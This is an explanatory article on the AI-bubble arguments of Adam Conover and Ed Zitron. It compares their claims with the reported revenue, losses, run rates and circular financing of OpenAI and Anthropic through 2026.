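# Adam Conover and Ed Zitron on the economics of AI and the claim that it is a bubble

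## What Conover and Zitron said, and when

Adam Conover, an American comedian, and Ed Zitron, an English writer and publicist, are prominent critics of the business of generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or video after training on large amounts of data. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their main claims are that the companies that build this software lose money on it, that they make their revenue look better than it is, and that the investment boom around them is a bubble, in which buyers pay well above what an asset's future income can support because they expect its price to keep rising.

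Zitron has made the financial case at length and with figures. Conover has mostly criticized hype and products that work badly. He has discussed the economics mainly in one video and in a July 2024 episode of his podcast, with Zitron as the guest.

### A comedian and a publicist

Conover became known for *Adam Ruins Everything*, a television comedy that aimed to debunk common misconceptions and ran on truTV from 2015 to 2019. Since 2019 he has hosted *Factually!*, a podcast of interviews with experts. He sits on the board of the Writers Guild of America West, a union of film and television writers, and served on its negotiating committee in 2023, when the writers went on strike over issues including AI. *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst in Hollywood?*, an article on the film site No Film School, describes him as a favorite explainer of AI during the strikes.

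Although Conover criticizes the AI industry, in 2025 he released a video promoting World, a cryptocurrency project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. He then apologized and said he would take no more of its money.

Zitron began as a video games journalist and moved into public relations around 2008. He founded his own agency, EZPR, in 2013 and wrote two books on public relations. He started his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, in 2020, and it had more than 50,000 subscribers by February 2025. He also hosts *Better Offline*, a podcast about Silicon Valley. The programmer Dan Luu, who set out to check Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes him as the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen.

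Zitron's central idea is older than his work on AI finances. In a 2023 issue of the newsletter he described a "rot economy", his name for an industry that pursues growth at the expense of its products. He argued that investors reward growth above all, so a company that already has most of the users it can get must get more out of each one, for instance by showing more advertisements, which makes the product worse. In March 2024 he made a similar argument in The Nation's *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024), a podcast about an industry that had begun chasing profits instead of making useful things. The next month he applied the idea to Google, accusing one of its executives, Prabhakar Raghavan, of damaging the search engine to increase advertising profits.

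### How an AI lab earns and spends money

AI labs are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have two main sources of income. People and firms subscribe to a chatbot or a coding tool, often at a fixed monthly price. Software developers pay for access to the model itself, usually by the amount of text it reads and writes. For example, a start-up that sells an AI legal assistant may have no model of its own and pay a lab each time a customer asks a question. Many other people use free versions.

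The costs begin with training, the computation that produces a model before anyone uses it. Thousands of specialized chips process a huge amount of text or images, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the material well. Labs do this repeatedly to update old models and build new ones.

The next expense is inference, the computation used each time a finished model answers a request. Zitron explained it to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025): something goes in, inference happens, and an output comes out. This expense sets generative AI apart from most earlier software. Once a company has written a word processor, one more user costs it almost nothing. Every chatbot answer uses chips and electricity, so a heavy user on a flat fee can cost the lab more than the fee brings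 in, and more customers do not automatically mean more profit. The lab also has to pay for salaries, offices and data.

All this computing happens in data centers, large buildings full of chips. Spending on them is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets. Much of it comes from companies bigger than the labs, above all Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which build data centers and rent computing power to the labs. These companies need the labs' payments to continue for years to recover what they spent on the buildings. A lab that pays out more cash than it takes in is "burning" cash, and has to cover the gap with money from investors or lenders. If investors stop funding the labs, the companies that built the data centers lose revenue too.

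### "A.I. is B.S."

Conover's first long treatment of the subject was a 25-minute YouTube video, "A.I. is B.S." Its targets included Tesla's Autopilot and Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat. Microsoft used that name only in 2023, so the video dates from that year. The fullest account of the video is *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave*, by Maggie Harrison Dupré of the technology site Futurism.

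Conover began by saying that artificial intelligence is a real field of computer science that has made major strides. He objected to "the marketing term AI", which he said companies attach to "barely functional products, all so they can jack up their stock price". He argued that investors in technology companies are not satisfied by profit alone. They want to hear that a company owns a disruptive technology with which it will dominate a whole industry, and in 2023 companies used the term "AI" to tell them this.

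He explained the fear of superintelligence, of machines that outthink people and take over, in the same way. He called it "a tech bro fantasy, designed to distract you from the real risk". He said the real risk was that companies were lying about what their products could do in order to sell people a worse version of things they already had, while stealing real people's work to make it. In one of his jokes, an insurer's AI billing department refused a customer's claim for seeing the health plan's AI therapist.

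GeekTyrant's *Adam Conover Talks About Problems with A.I. in New Video* appears to cover the same video, although it gives the length as under 20 minutes. In the video, Conover also discussed technology ethicists whom Google and Microsoft had fired after they pointed out problems, and accused Tesla of lying about AI in its videos. He conceded that AI has useful applications, such as collision detection in cars and video game characters that adapt to the player.

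This is an argument about motives, and neither write-up mentions Conover discussing any lab's accounts. It fits listed companies such as Tesla and Microsoft better than OpenAI, which had investors to persuade in 2023 but no public share price to lift. The argument also relies partly on Conover's view that chatbots are glorified autocorrect. Harrison Dupré noted at the time that not everyone would accept this sweeping conclusion, and it has fitted the models less well each year since. The point about share prices could still hold without it, because a company can exaggerate a product that works.

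### How Zitron came to the subject

Zitron told Bateman in November 2025 that his interest in the subject began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. The reaction among OpenAI's staff struck him as cult-like, and he could not remember anyone feeling that way about the iPhone or cloud computing. He looked at the products, which generated text and images, did not think they were especially good, and wondered why people were so excited.

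So he tried to find out how much money companies were making from AI. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were all promoting it, he said, but none wanted to disclose what they earned from it, let alone what they lost. He could consistently establish only that it was very expensive. He made up his mind after a report in the technology publication The Information, which he dated to June 2024, that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. After that, he said, he found losses wherever he looked.

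Conover had started from the sales pitch and Zitron from the missing figures. They found common ground in the idea of the rot economy, which explains why a company might push a weak product so hard.

### The July 2024 episode

They put the two halves together in Factually!'s *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron* (2024), a 76-minute episode released on 3 July 2024. Three short written accounts describe it. The show's own description lists the topics without attributing them to host or guest, but No Film School's article does attribute them. Coconote's *AI Hype and Tech Industry's Future* (2024) is a set of apparently machine-made notes that seldom identifies the speaker but follows the order of the conversation.

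According to the description, ChatGPT burns "obscene amounts of cash daily with little return". The notes put the cost of running OpenAI's system at $700,000 a day. That figure appears before Zitron's introduction, so it probably comes from Conover's opening remarks. Over a year it comes to about $255 million, roughly a twentieth of the loss that The Information projected for OpenAI in 2024, so it can account for only a small part of the company's costs. No Film School reports that Conover also criticized Google and Facebook for spending massively on AI research without tangible results, and attributed much of the excitement to marketing.

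The episode's example of a bad product was Google's search engine, which had begun answering some questions with text written by AI. Some of the answers were absurd, including the one in the notes, which recommends putting glue in pizza sauce. Conover saw the change as a case of a company putting profit before quality, which is very close to what Zitron had written about Google in April.

No Film School also attributes the argument about training data to Conover. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn from text that people have written, and developers had improved them partly by training them on more of it. The supply of that text is finite. The show's description cites a recent study which found that companies would soon run out of new material, and Conover concluded that the models might not improve much more. This matters a good deal for the economics because investors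 were paying for what the models would become. The argument's weak step is the assumption that new human text is the only way to improve a model. The models did go on improving.

Zitron argued that technology companies had harmed their products by committing themselves to a rate of growth they could not sustain, and that this could end in disaster. His main example was Facebook. In Coconote's version, he described a site so full of advertisements and irrelevant material that people were using it less, with AI-made oddities such as "shrimp Jesus" filling the gaps. He also objected to how its parent company, Meta, counted its audience. Meta gave a combined figure for people using any of its "family" of apps instead of ordinary user numbers for Facebook, making it hard to see whether one app is shrinking. He makes a similar complaint in his later work on AI revenue, about a company choosing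 figures that make it look good.

The notes compare AI with two earlier enthusiasms, cryptocurrency and the metaverse (Meta's project for a shared virtual world). The link to the rot economy is that financial markets demand growth, so companies whose main products have stopped growing promise more from a new product than it can do.

According to the description, the two discussed "the impending burst of the AI bubble." No Film School attributes the forecast of an imminent burst to Conover and a looser warning of eventual disaster to Zitron. Neither man gives a date or says what would count as a burst in any of the three accounts. Still, "imminent" suggests it would happen soon, and the burst had not come by December 2026, 29 months later.

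The conversation ended more hopefully than its title suggests. Zitron said he remained optimistic about technology because of young innovators who wanted to build sustainable and useful products. The notes also include an expectation that regulators, especially in the European Union, would reshape the AI business, but they don't name the speaker. Zitron's optimism is consistent with the rest of his argument, because he is criticizing large companies that have run out of ways to grow. He has since been writing a book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, on the need for start-ups to challenge them.

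### After July 2024

Conover and Zitron have recorded together at least four more times, but the descriptions of those recordings contain no claim about the labs' finances. *The AI Hoax is Destroying America with Ed Zitron*, a *Factually!* episode released on 26 February 2025, was announced as a discussion of Elon Musk's cuts to the federal government and the technology executives gathering around President Trump. In January 2026, Conover was a guest on three episodes of Zitron's podcast, *Better Offline*, from the Consumer Electronics Show, an annual trade fair in Las Vegas. The listings under Apple Podcasts' *Adam Conover* describe the two men and a group of reporters and comedians discussing very slow laundry robots, an "agent-powered" barbecue and language models with access to people's taxes.

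On his own show, Conover has lately given more time to the dangers of AI than to its finances. On 24 December 2025 he and Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, discussed lawsuits over suicides and whether AI can ever be safe. In March, in Factually!'s *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2026), he brought back two Princeton researchers who treat AI as a normal technology and reject the idea of a coming superintelligence. Their view is closer to his own in "A.I. is B.S." In June 2026 he released a video called "Welp, everyone HATES A.I."; a monologue in the podcast's feed, Factually!'s *Here's Proof EVERYONE hates A.I*, is probably the same piece. According to the blurb, even the heads of technology companies have begun to admit that AI is unpopular.

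Zitron has meanwhile made the financial argument his full-time subject. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to the American ones and far cheaper to make, and technology shares fell. In WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, recorded that week, Brooke Gladstone introduced him as someone who had been warning for some time that the bubble was ready to burst. The journalist Eric Newcomer, who argued with him in *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI*, said Zitron's message was that AI is a bubble and is about to burst.

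Bateman asked Zitron whether a person has to think the technology is bad to believe in the bubble. Zitron said that large language models were "not a bad idea" on their face and did somewhat interesting things, but that he objected to the expense and to the harm done to the environment and to the people whose work the companies had taken. He was also unimpressed by the products. When Bateman described using ChatGPT to work out whether he and his wife should file their taxes jointly, Zitron called it a better kind of search, the kind Google might have built if it had not been focused on advertising. Bateman replied that no search page could have worked with his own figures. Zitron answered that a reader can at least check who wrote a web page. He said that a friend of his, a nuclear safety specialist, had asked ChatGPT how to put out chemical fires and had several times received advice that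 would have caused an explosion.

Zitron's two lines of criticism support each other in this exchange. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment look absurd if the uses are mediocre, but might only be early if the uses are valuable. Zitron also told Bateman that the models had stopped getting better and that "what we're seeing today is pretty much what they're always gonna be like", but the models of 2026 are better than he forecast. His argument did not depend on that forecast. He allowed that a person could dislike the technology now and have hopes for it later, "but I think the financial side just overrides any hope there is".

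## Whether AI companies lose money

OpenAI lost money in 2024 and 2025 and was still spending more than it earned in early 2026. Its closest rival, Anthropic, also lost money in both years, but made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 before returning to a small loss. Zitron's claim still holds for OpenAI but is partly out of date for Anthropic. How serious the losses are depends on which kind of loss a critic means.

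### Gross margin, operating loss and cash burn

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI lab is largely inference. A lab that charges $1 for answers that cost $1.20 to produce has a negative gross margin and loses more with every customer it adds. An operating loss is the amount by which all running costs, including research and training, exceed revenue. Cash burn can be much smaller than the operating loss, because paying staff in shares counts as an expense but uses no cash.

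OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show how much these measures can differ. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) published figures from audited documents leaked to him and verified by the Financial Times. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $7.5 billion on the direct cost of that revenue, a gross margin of about 43%. It also spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing and $1.57 billion on administration. That left an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which would still have been more than $13 billion if serving customers had cost nothing.

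OpenAI's net loss was larger still, at $38.5 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge. Some investors held rights that could turn into shares, and accounting rules treated those rights as a debt. As OpenAI's value rose, so did the debt, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, 赵's Chinese summary of the Financial Times's reporting, gives a loss of about $8 billion without that charge and other non-cash items, such as pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft. That figure is the closest of these to cash burn. So OpenAI lost $8 billion, $21 billion or $38.5 billion in 2025, depending on the measure. Zitron's "nearly 8X" compares net losses, while the operating loss grew about 2.4 times.

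### "Spent $9 billion to lose $5 billion"

Zitron has said that OpenAI spent $9 billion to lose $5 billion in 2024. That implies revenue of about $4 billion, or $2.25 spent for every dollar earned. The loss estimate comes from the report in The Information that convinced him. He dated the report to June 2024, but it appeared on 24 July, three weeks after the episode with Conover, so it can't have informed their conversation.

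The slogan understated OpenAI's losses. According to the leaked accounts, the company earned $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $12.48 billion, or $3.37 for every dollar earned, for an operating loss of $8.78 billion. Earlier estimates may have left out non-cash costs.

OpenAI's accounts do contain a loss of about $5 billion. Its net loss was $8.84 billion, and it assigned $3.74 billion of that to "noncontrolling members", leaving $5.09 billion attributable to the company itself. Zitron wrote that it was unclear what this meant. In ordinary accounting, the amount assigned to noncontrolling members is the part of the loss that falls on other owners, and it doesn't reduce the business's total loss. A journalist's forecast from July 2024 is unlikely to have referred to the $5.09 billion figure, so the match is probably a coincidence.

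### Revenue and losses since 2024

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives its yearly revenue, and Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) gives its operating losses for 2024 and 2025, from a draft that Reuters had seen. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from the amended filing, as described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's 2026 revenue comes from press reports collected in Zitron's *Running Dry* (2026). The last column divides total operating costs by revenue.

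| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Spent per $1 earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | $3.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $2.60 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | $12.4 billion | no figure reported | – |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $8.72 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.06 billion | $2.76 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | $1.04 |
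| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.03 |

Anthropic went from a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter to a profit of $974 million in the second, which Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls its first-ever operating profit. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was the same kind of charge that inflated OpenAI's loss, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

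The prospectus also settled an argument about whether the profit was real. A month before the public filing, the technology blogger John Gruber had called anyone who believed in it crazy. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, linked to a post by Zitron about Anthropic's "profitability swindle" and predicted that the company would not make such claims in writing. The company then made them in a document for which it is legally liable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went to the other extreme and called the company simply "profitable", noting that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That fairly describes its cash, but the company had an operating loss for the half-year and another in the next quarter.

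Of Anthropic and OpenAI, only Anthropic has published audited accounts. American rules require a prospectus to include audited yearly statements, but Anthropic's 2026 figures, including the profitable quarter, are unaudited. The company has since gone public, raising $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI's accounts are audited but unpublished, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes them as "reported, not filed". None of the figures reported for OpenAI shows a profitable quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $12.1 billion on research and the direct cost of revenue alone.

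### Whether costs rise in step with revenue

Zitron argues that an AI lab can't become profitable by growing, as an ordinary software company can, because more use requires more spending on inference. In October 2025 he reported, citing documents he had seen, that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud services in the first nine months of that year. He estimated its revenue for the same period at $2.55 billion. The next month he reported that OpenAI had spent about $8.7 billion on inference at Microsoft over those nine months.

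Anthropic's prospectus supports Zitron's claim for 2025, when the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. That is worse than Zitron's figure for Amazon alone. But *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Between the first and second quarters, its revenue grew by $6.8 billion and its total costs by only $4.2 billion.

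In the next quarter, costs rose by $6.9 billion and revenue by only $5.4 billion. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of computing that it had rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's costs do rise with use, but they don't closely track revenue, and they depend heavily on how well the company predicts its need for chips.

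OpenAI fits Zitron's description better. Its direct cost of revenue grew more slowly than its revenue in 2025 (2.8 times versus 3.5 times). But its payments to Microsoft, which cover training as well as inference, rose from an average of $4.3 billion a quarter in 2025 to about $10 billion in Microsoft's latest quarter. OpenAI's quarterly revenue roughly doubled over a similar period, from an average of $3.3 billion to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

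The two sets of OpenAI documents also seem to conflict. The audited accounts list $6.05 billion of the year's payments to Microsoft under cost of revenue, less than the $8.7 billion Zitron had reported for inference in the first nine months. Both figures can be right if OpenAI books some inference elsewhere, such as inference for free users or its own researchers. Counting all $8.7 billion as a cost of serving customers would cut the gross margin from 43% to about 22%, and including inference from the last three months would lower it further.

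### Flat subscriptions

Zitron also argues that monthly subscriptions conceal costs. In July 2025 he pointed to a public leaderboard where users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compared their usage. Some people on a $200 plan had used thousands of dollars' worth in a month, measured at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its own $200 plan because people used it more than expected, and Anthropic said that July that one subscriber had consumed "tens of thousands" of dollars in usage.

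List prices overstate the loss, however, because they include the lab's margin. Light users also pay for part of what heavy users consume. Suppose ten people each pay $200 a month and inference costs half the list price. Nine use $100 worth at list prices, and the tenth uses $5,000 worth. The lab collects $2,000 and spends $2,950. If it limits the tenth person to $1,000 worth, it spends $950 and makes money on the group. Anthropic announced weekly limits when it disclosed its extreme case.

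The subsidy therefore matters most at companies that get most of their revenue from subscriptions. Anthropic, however, got most of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from customers who pay for the amount of text the models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects payment by use to replace subscriptions. That would end the subsidy, but customers would also see what their use costs, and the same analyst doubts whether anyone knows how durable the revenue is.

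### Amodei's argument about the profit of each model

In an August 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested looking at the losses differently, by treating each model as a separate business. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 million in 2023 to train a model that brings in $200 million in 2024. The lab spends $1 billion in 2024 to train a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and spends $10 billion in 2025 on a third.

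| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next one | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

The company's loss grows about tenfold in a year, even though each finished model has earned twice what it cost to train. On this account, the losses are an investment and will shrink once training budgets stop growing so fast.

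The table leaves out the cost of inference, which affects whether the argument holds. A model that earns twice its training cost breaks even only if the lab keeps half of that revenue after paying to serve customers. At OpenAI's 2025 gross margin of 43%, the lab would keep about $850 million of the $1 billion model's $2 billion in revenue and never recover the training cost. The argument also assumes that each larger model brings in proportionally more revenue. If the $10 billion model brought in only $5 billion, the loss would be several times the combined profits of both earlier models.

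Zitron leads with the company's whole loss, including research, rather than separating the models in this way. He wrote of OpenAI's accounts that he was not sure how the company would reach "any kind of sustainability or profitability". In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) likewise includes "tens of billions of dollars of training compute" in the price of a technology he finds interesting but mediocre. On this view, training is a running cost like rent. A lab that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model, so it never gets to keep the profit from the previous one.

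A rough test using OpenAI's accounts supports Zitron. If OpenAI's 2024 research produced the models it sold in 2025, then it spent $7.81 billion on research and earned $5.57 billion from those models after direct costs. To recover the $19.18 billion it spent on research in 2025 at the same margin, OpenAI would need about $45 billion of revenue in 2026, and it took in $12.4 billion in the first half. The test is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because research spending also covers failed experiments and models that will earn money later.

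Anthropic's results support Amodei's position. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of less than $1.3 billion while still developing new models. In the second quarter, income from its existing products more than covered that development. But the company has since committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Tully found that it could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of contracts detailed in the first version of the prospectus, so it would owe that money even if its next models disappointed.

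Zitron expects the matter to end "when the money runs out". In *Running Dry* he pointed out that OpenAI had sought $30 billion from investors in the autumn of 2026 and raised $11 billion, less than it spends on computing in a quarter. But OpenAI also has revenue, and it held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. The Information put its cash burn for the first quarter at $3.7 billion, and at that rate the reserve would last almost five years. Amazon and SoftBank have since added a total of $65 billion. OpenAI seems unlikely to run short of cash soon unless its burn rises steeply, which could happen because its payments to Microsoft are growing.

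Accounts for a single model over its whole life would come closest to settling the disagreement. They would show what the model cost to train, including failed attempts, what it earned before a newer one replaced it, and what it cost to run for paying and free users. Amodei's argument would fail if models regularly went out of date before earning back their training costs. Several years of operating profit at a lab that kept training new models would refute Zitron's, but Anthropic has so far made an operating profit for one quarter.

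## Whether reported AI revenue is inflated

All these comparisons take the labs' reported revenue at face value, which Zitron thinks is a mistake. He argues that the labs publish a flattering measure of their sales, that some of the money circulates among the same few companies, that the labs' forecasts can't come true, and that the labs' customers get little in return. Accounts published since show that the sales were real and that he was wrong about the main discrepancy he reported. His doubts about customers' returns have held up better.

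In his March 2026 article *The Beginning Of History*, Zitron called annualized revenue "a deliberate attempt to obfuscate things". In the same article, he wrote of Anthropic that "the deception was intentional", but also that he was "not stating that it is lying".

In the written accounts of the July 2024 episode, Conover makes none of these points about revenue. The closest he comes is a complaint about what Google and Facebook got for the money they spent on AI research.

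### The annualized run rate

An annualized run rate is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, usually one month's revenue times twelve. Suppose a lab has sales of $100 million in January, and its monthly sales rise by $50 million every month, reaching $650 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $4.5 billion, but its December run rate is $7.8 billion. Both figures are true, but the run rate is what customers would pay over the next year if sales stayed at December's level. A reader who mistakes it for the year's sales overestimates them by 73%.

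In 2025 Zitron called annualized revenue "one of the most regularly-abused statistics in the startup world", partly because companies calculate it in different ways. In *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers complained that it isn't quite what investors need to know. The technology analyst Benedict Evans also objected to it in his newsletter.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adding twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters column quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. One unusual month can therefore distort the result. Willison also repeats an anonymous AI consultant's story, first published by Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars in a month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. He points out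 that this alone would add $6 billion to the run rate, about an eighth of the $47 billion that Anthropic was reporting at the time.

Anthropic's accounts now make it possible to check its run rates. Evans (2026) lists them as $9 billion at the end of December 2025, $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in early April. If sales rose evenly between those announcements, Anthropic would have taken in about $4 billion in the first quarter. The actual figure was $4.73 billion, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). The run rates were too low, probably because each one averaged the previous four weeks while sales were climbing. OpenAI's statement in the spring that it was bringing in $2 billion a month also fits its results, which averaged $1.9 billion a month in the first quarter and $2.2 billion in the second.

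For a growing company, a run rate overstates the past year's revenue and understates the next year's. When Anthropic's run rate was $19 billion, Understanding AI's *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble* noted that the company hadn't yet earned that much, but would easily pass $15 billion in 2026 if customers kept spending at the same rate. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of that year was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

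Comparisons between the labs are less reliable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts some sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI's gives $80 of revenue and the same profit. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so part of its lead over OpenAI may come from this difference in accounting.

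### Zitron's reconstruction of Anthropic's 2025 revenue

Zitron's most specific accusation was that somebody had misled the press about Anthropic's revenue. He based it on an affidavit from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. In the affidavit, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, stated that the company's revenue had exceeded "$5 billion to date", which Zitron took to mean by 9 March 2026. Press reports had put revenue for 2025 alone at $4.5 billion, and Zitron calculated from the run rates that Anthropic had made another $2.16 billion in January and February, which would bring the total to well over $6 billion.

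To test this, he converted the published run rates into monthly revenue and added them up, estimating revenue for the periods they didn't cover. He got $6.66 billion since January 2025, although the amounts printed in his article add up to only $6.05 billion. His total for 2025 alone was $3.642 billion, and he wrote that there wasn't "a chance in Hell" that Anthropic had made $4.5 billion that year.

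Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who runs Understanding AI, checked the spreadsheet and found mistakes in the dates. Luu quotes his list:

- It leaves out 1–10 February.
- It counts 1–10 March twice.
- It treats the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one.
- It leaves out the period from 21 October to 1 November.

The February and March mistakes roughly cancel out, but the later ones are much larger. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $5 billion to $7 billion that autumn, so the missing month was worth between $420 million and $580 million, and the missing days in October about $210 million. Adding these amounts brings Zitron's total to between $4.3 billion and $4.4 billion. The prospectus reports 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

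The $5 billion figure in the affidavit also has an ordinary explanation. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it covered 2023 through December 2025, according to an extract that a commenter, SilverElfin, posted in a forum thread started by latinodev. The prospectus supports this, since revenue for 2024 and 2025 totals just under $5 billion and any 2023 sales would bring it to about the figure Rao gave. His phrase "to date" was misleading because the total stopped more than two months before the affidavit.

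Zitron's article carries no correction. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, simianwords, linked to Lee's posts on X and wrote that Zitron had refused to fix the error, but gave no evidence of this. The accusation also spread to other sites, including flyingpenguin, where *Where's Ed* repeated it with the example of a lemonade stand that sells $10 worth in July and boasts of a pace of $120 a year.

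The method itself was sound. In the summer of 2025, Zitron's *How Much Money Do OpenAI And Anthropic Actually Make?* used monthly figures to estimate that Anthropic made about $1.5 billion from January to July. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion. July, at an annualized run rate of $4 billion to $5 billion, adds $330 million to $420 million, bringing the total very close to Zitron's estimate.

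### Money that circulates

Circular financing is a deal in which a company invests in another, which then uses the money to buy the investor's chips or computing. Google and Anthropic have such a deal. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend $111.1 billion with Google, mostly on computing, according to the draft prospectus described by Dina.

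Suppose Google pays $10 billion for a stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends the money on renting Google's chips. Google gets its cash back and keeps the stake, so in effect it has swapped computing for shares. It also records $10 billion of revenue, though no outside customer has paid anything. The deal doesn't inflate Anthropic's revenue, because money from selling shares doesn't count as revenue.

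Google's revenue from Anthropic reflects outside demand if Anthropic pays with money from customers rather than investors. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered little more than a third of its operating costs, and investors in effect paid the rest. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in more cash than they used, so customers' payments were enough to cover its computing bills, and Google's revenue from it largely reflected outside demand.

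That could change, because the contract requires Anthropic to pay Google the difference if Anthropic uses less computing than it promised. Google would then keep receiving money even if Anthropic's customers left, for as long as Anthropic could pay.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft look more circular. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, or about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. That is more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so some of the money had to come from other sources, chiefly investors, and Microsoft is one of the largest.

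A lab's revenue can also depend on investors' money. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic* named the coding start-up Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot as Anthropic's two largest customers. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's revenue could come from one of its own investors, as payment for Copilot's use of Claude. Zitron's sources told him that Cursor was spending more than its revenue on access to models. If so, Cursor's investors were paying part of its bill. This is circular only if the same investors also own the lab, but the lab's sales to Cursor would shrink if the funding stopped.

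However, these two customers can't explain most of Anthropic's growth. Two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, but in 2026 its five largest customers together provided about a quarter of a much bigger total. Some of its other customers are presumably start-ups that also depend on investors' money.

Zitron also sees signs of circular financing in a data center project in Abilene, Texas. Bloomberg reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had put down a $150 million deposit while the developer tried to secure Meta as a tenant. Zitron found this strange because Meta has plenty of cash. But Meta's wealth also weakens the example, since the company could pay for the computing out of its own profits. Nvidia's deposit looks more like a discount to win a customer.

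### Forecasts that Zitron called impossible

In *Annualized Revenues Are BS*, a 2025 podcast monologue, Zitron argued that OpenAI and Anthropic used run rates to hide that they were "nowhere near their yearly revenue projections". At the start of that year, Anthropic had projected revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case, according to Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo of The Information. Its actual revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion.

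Zitron was also skeptical in May 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, he remarked on the report's certainty so early in the year. Revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion.

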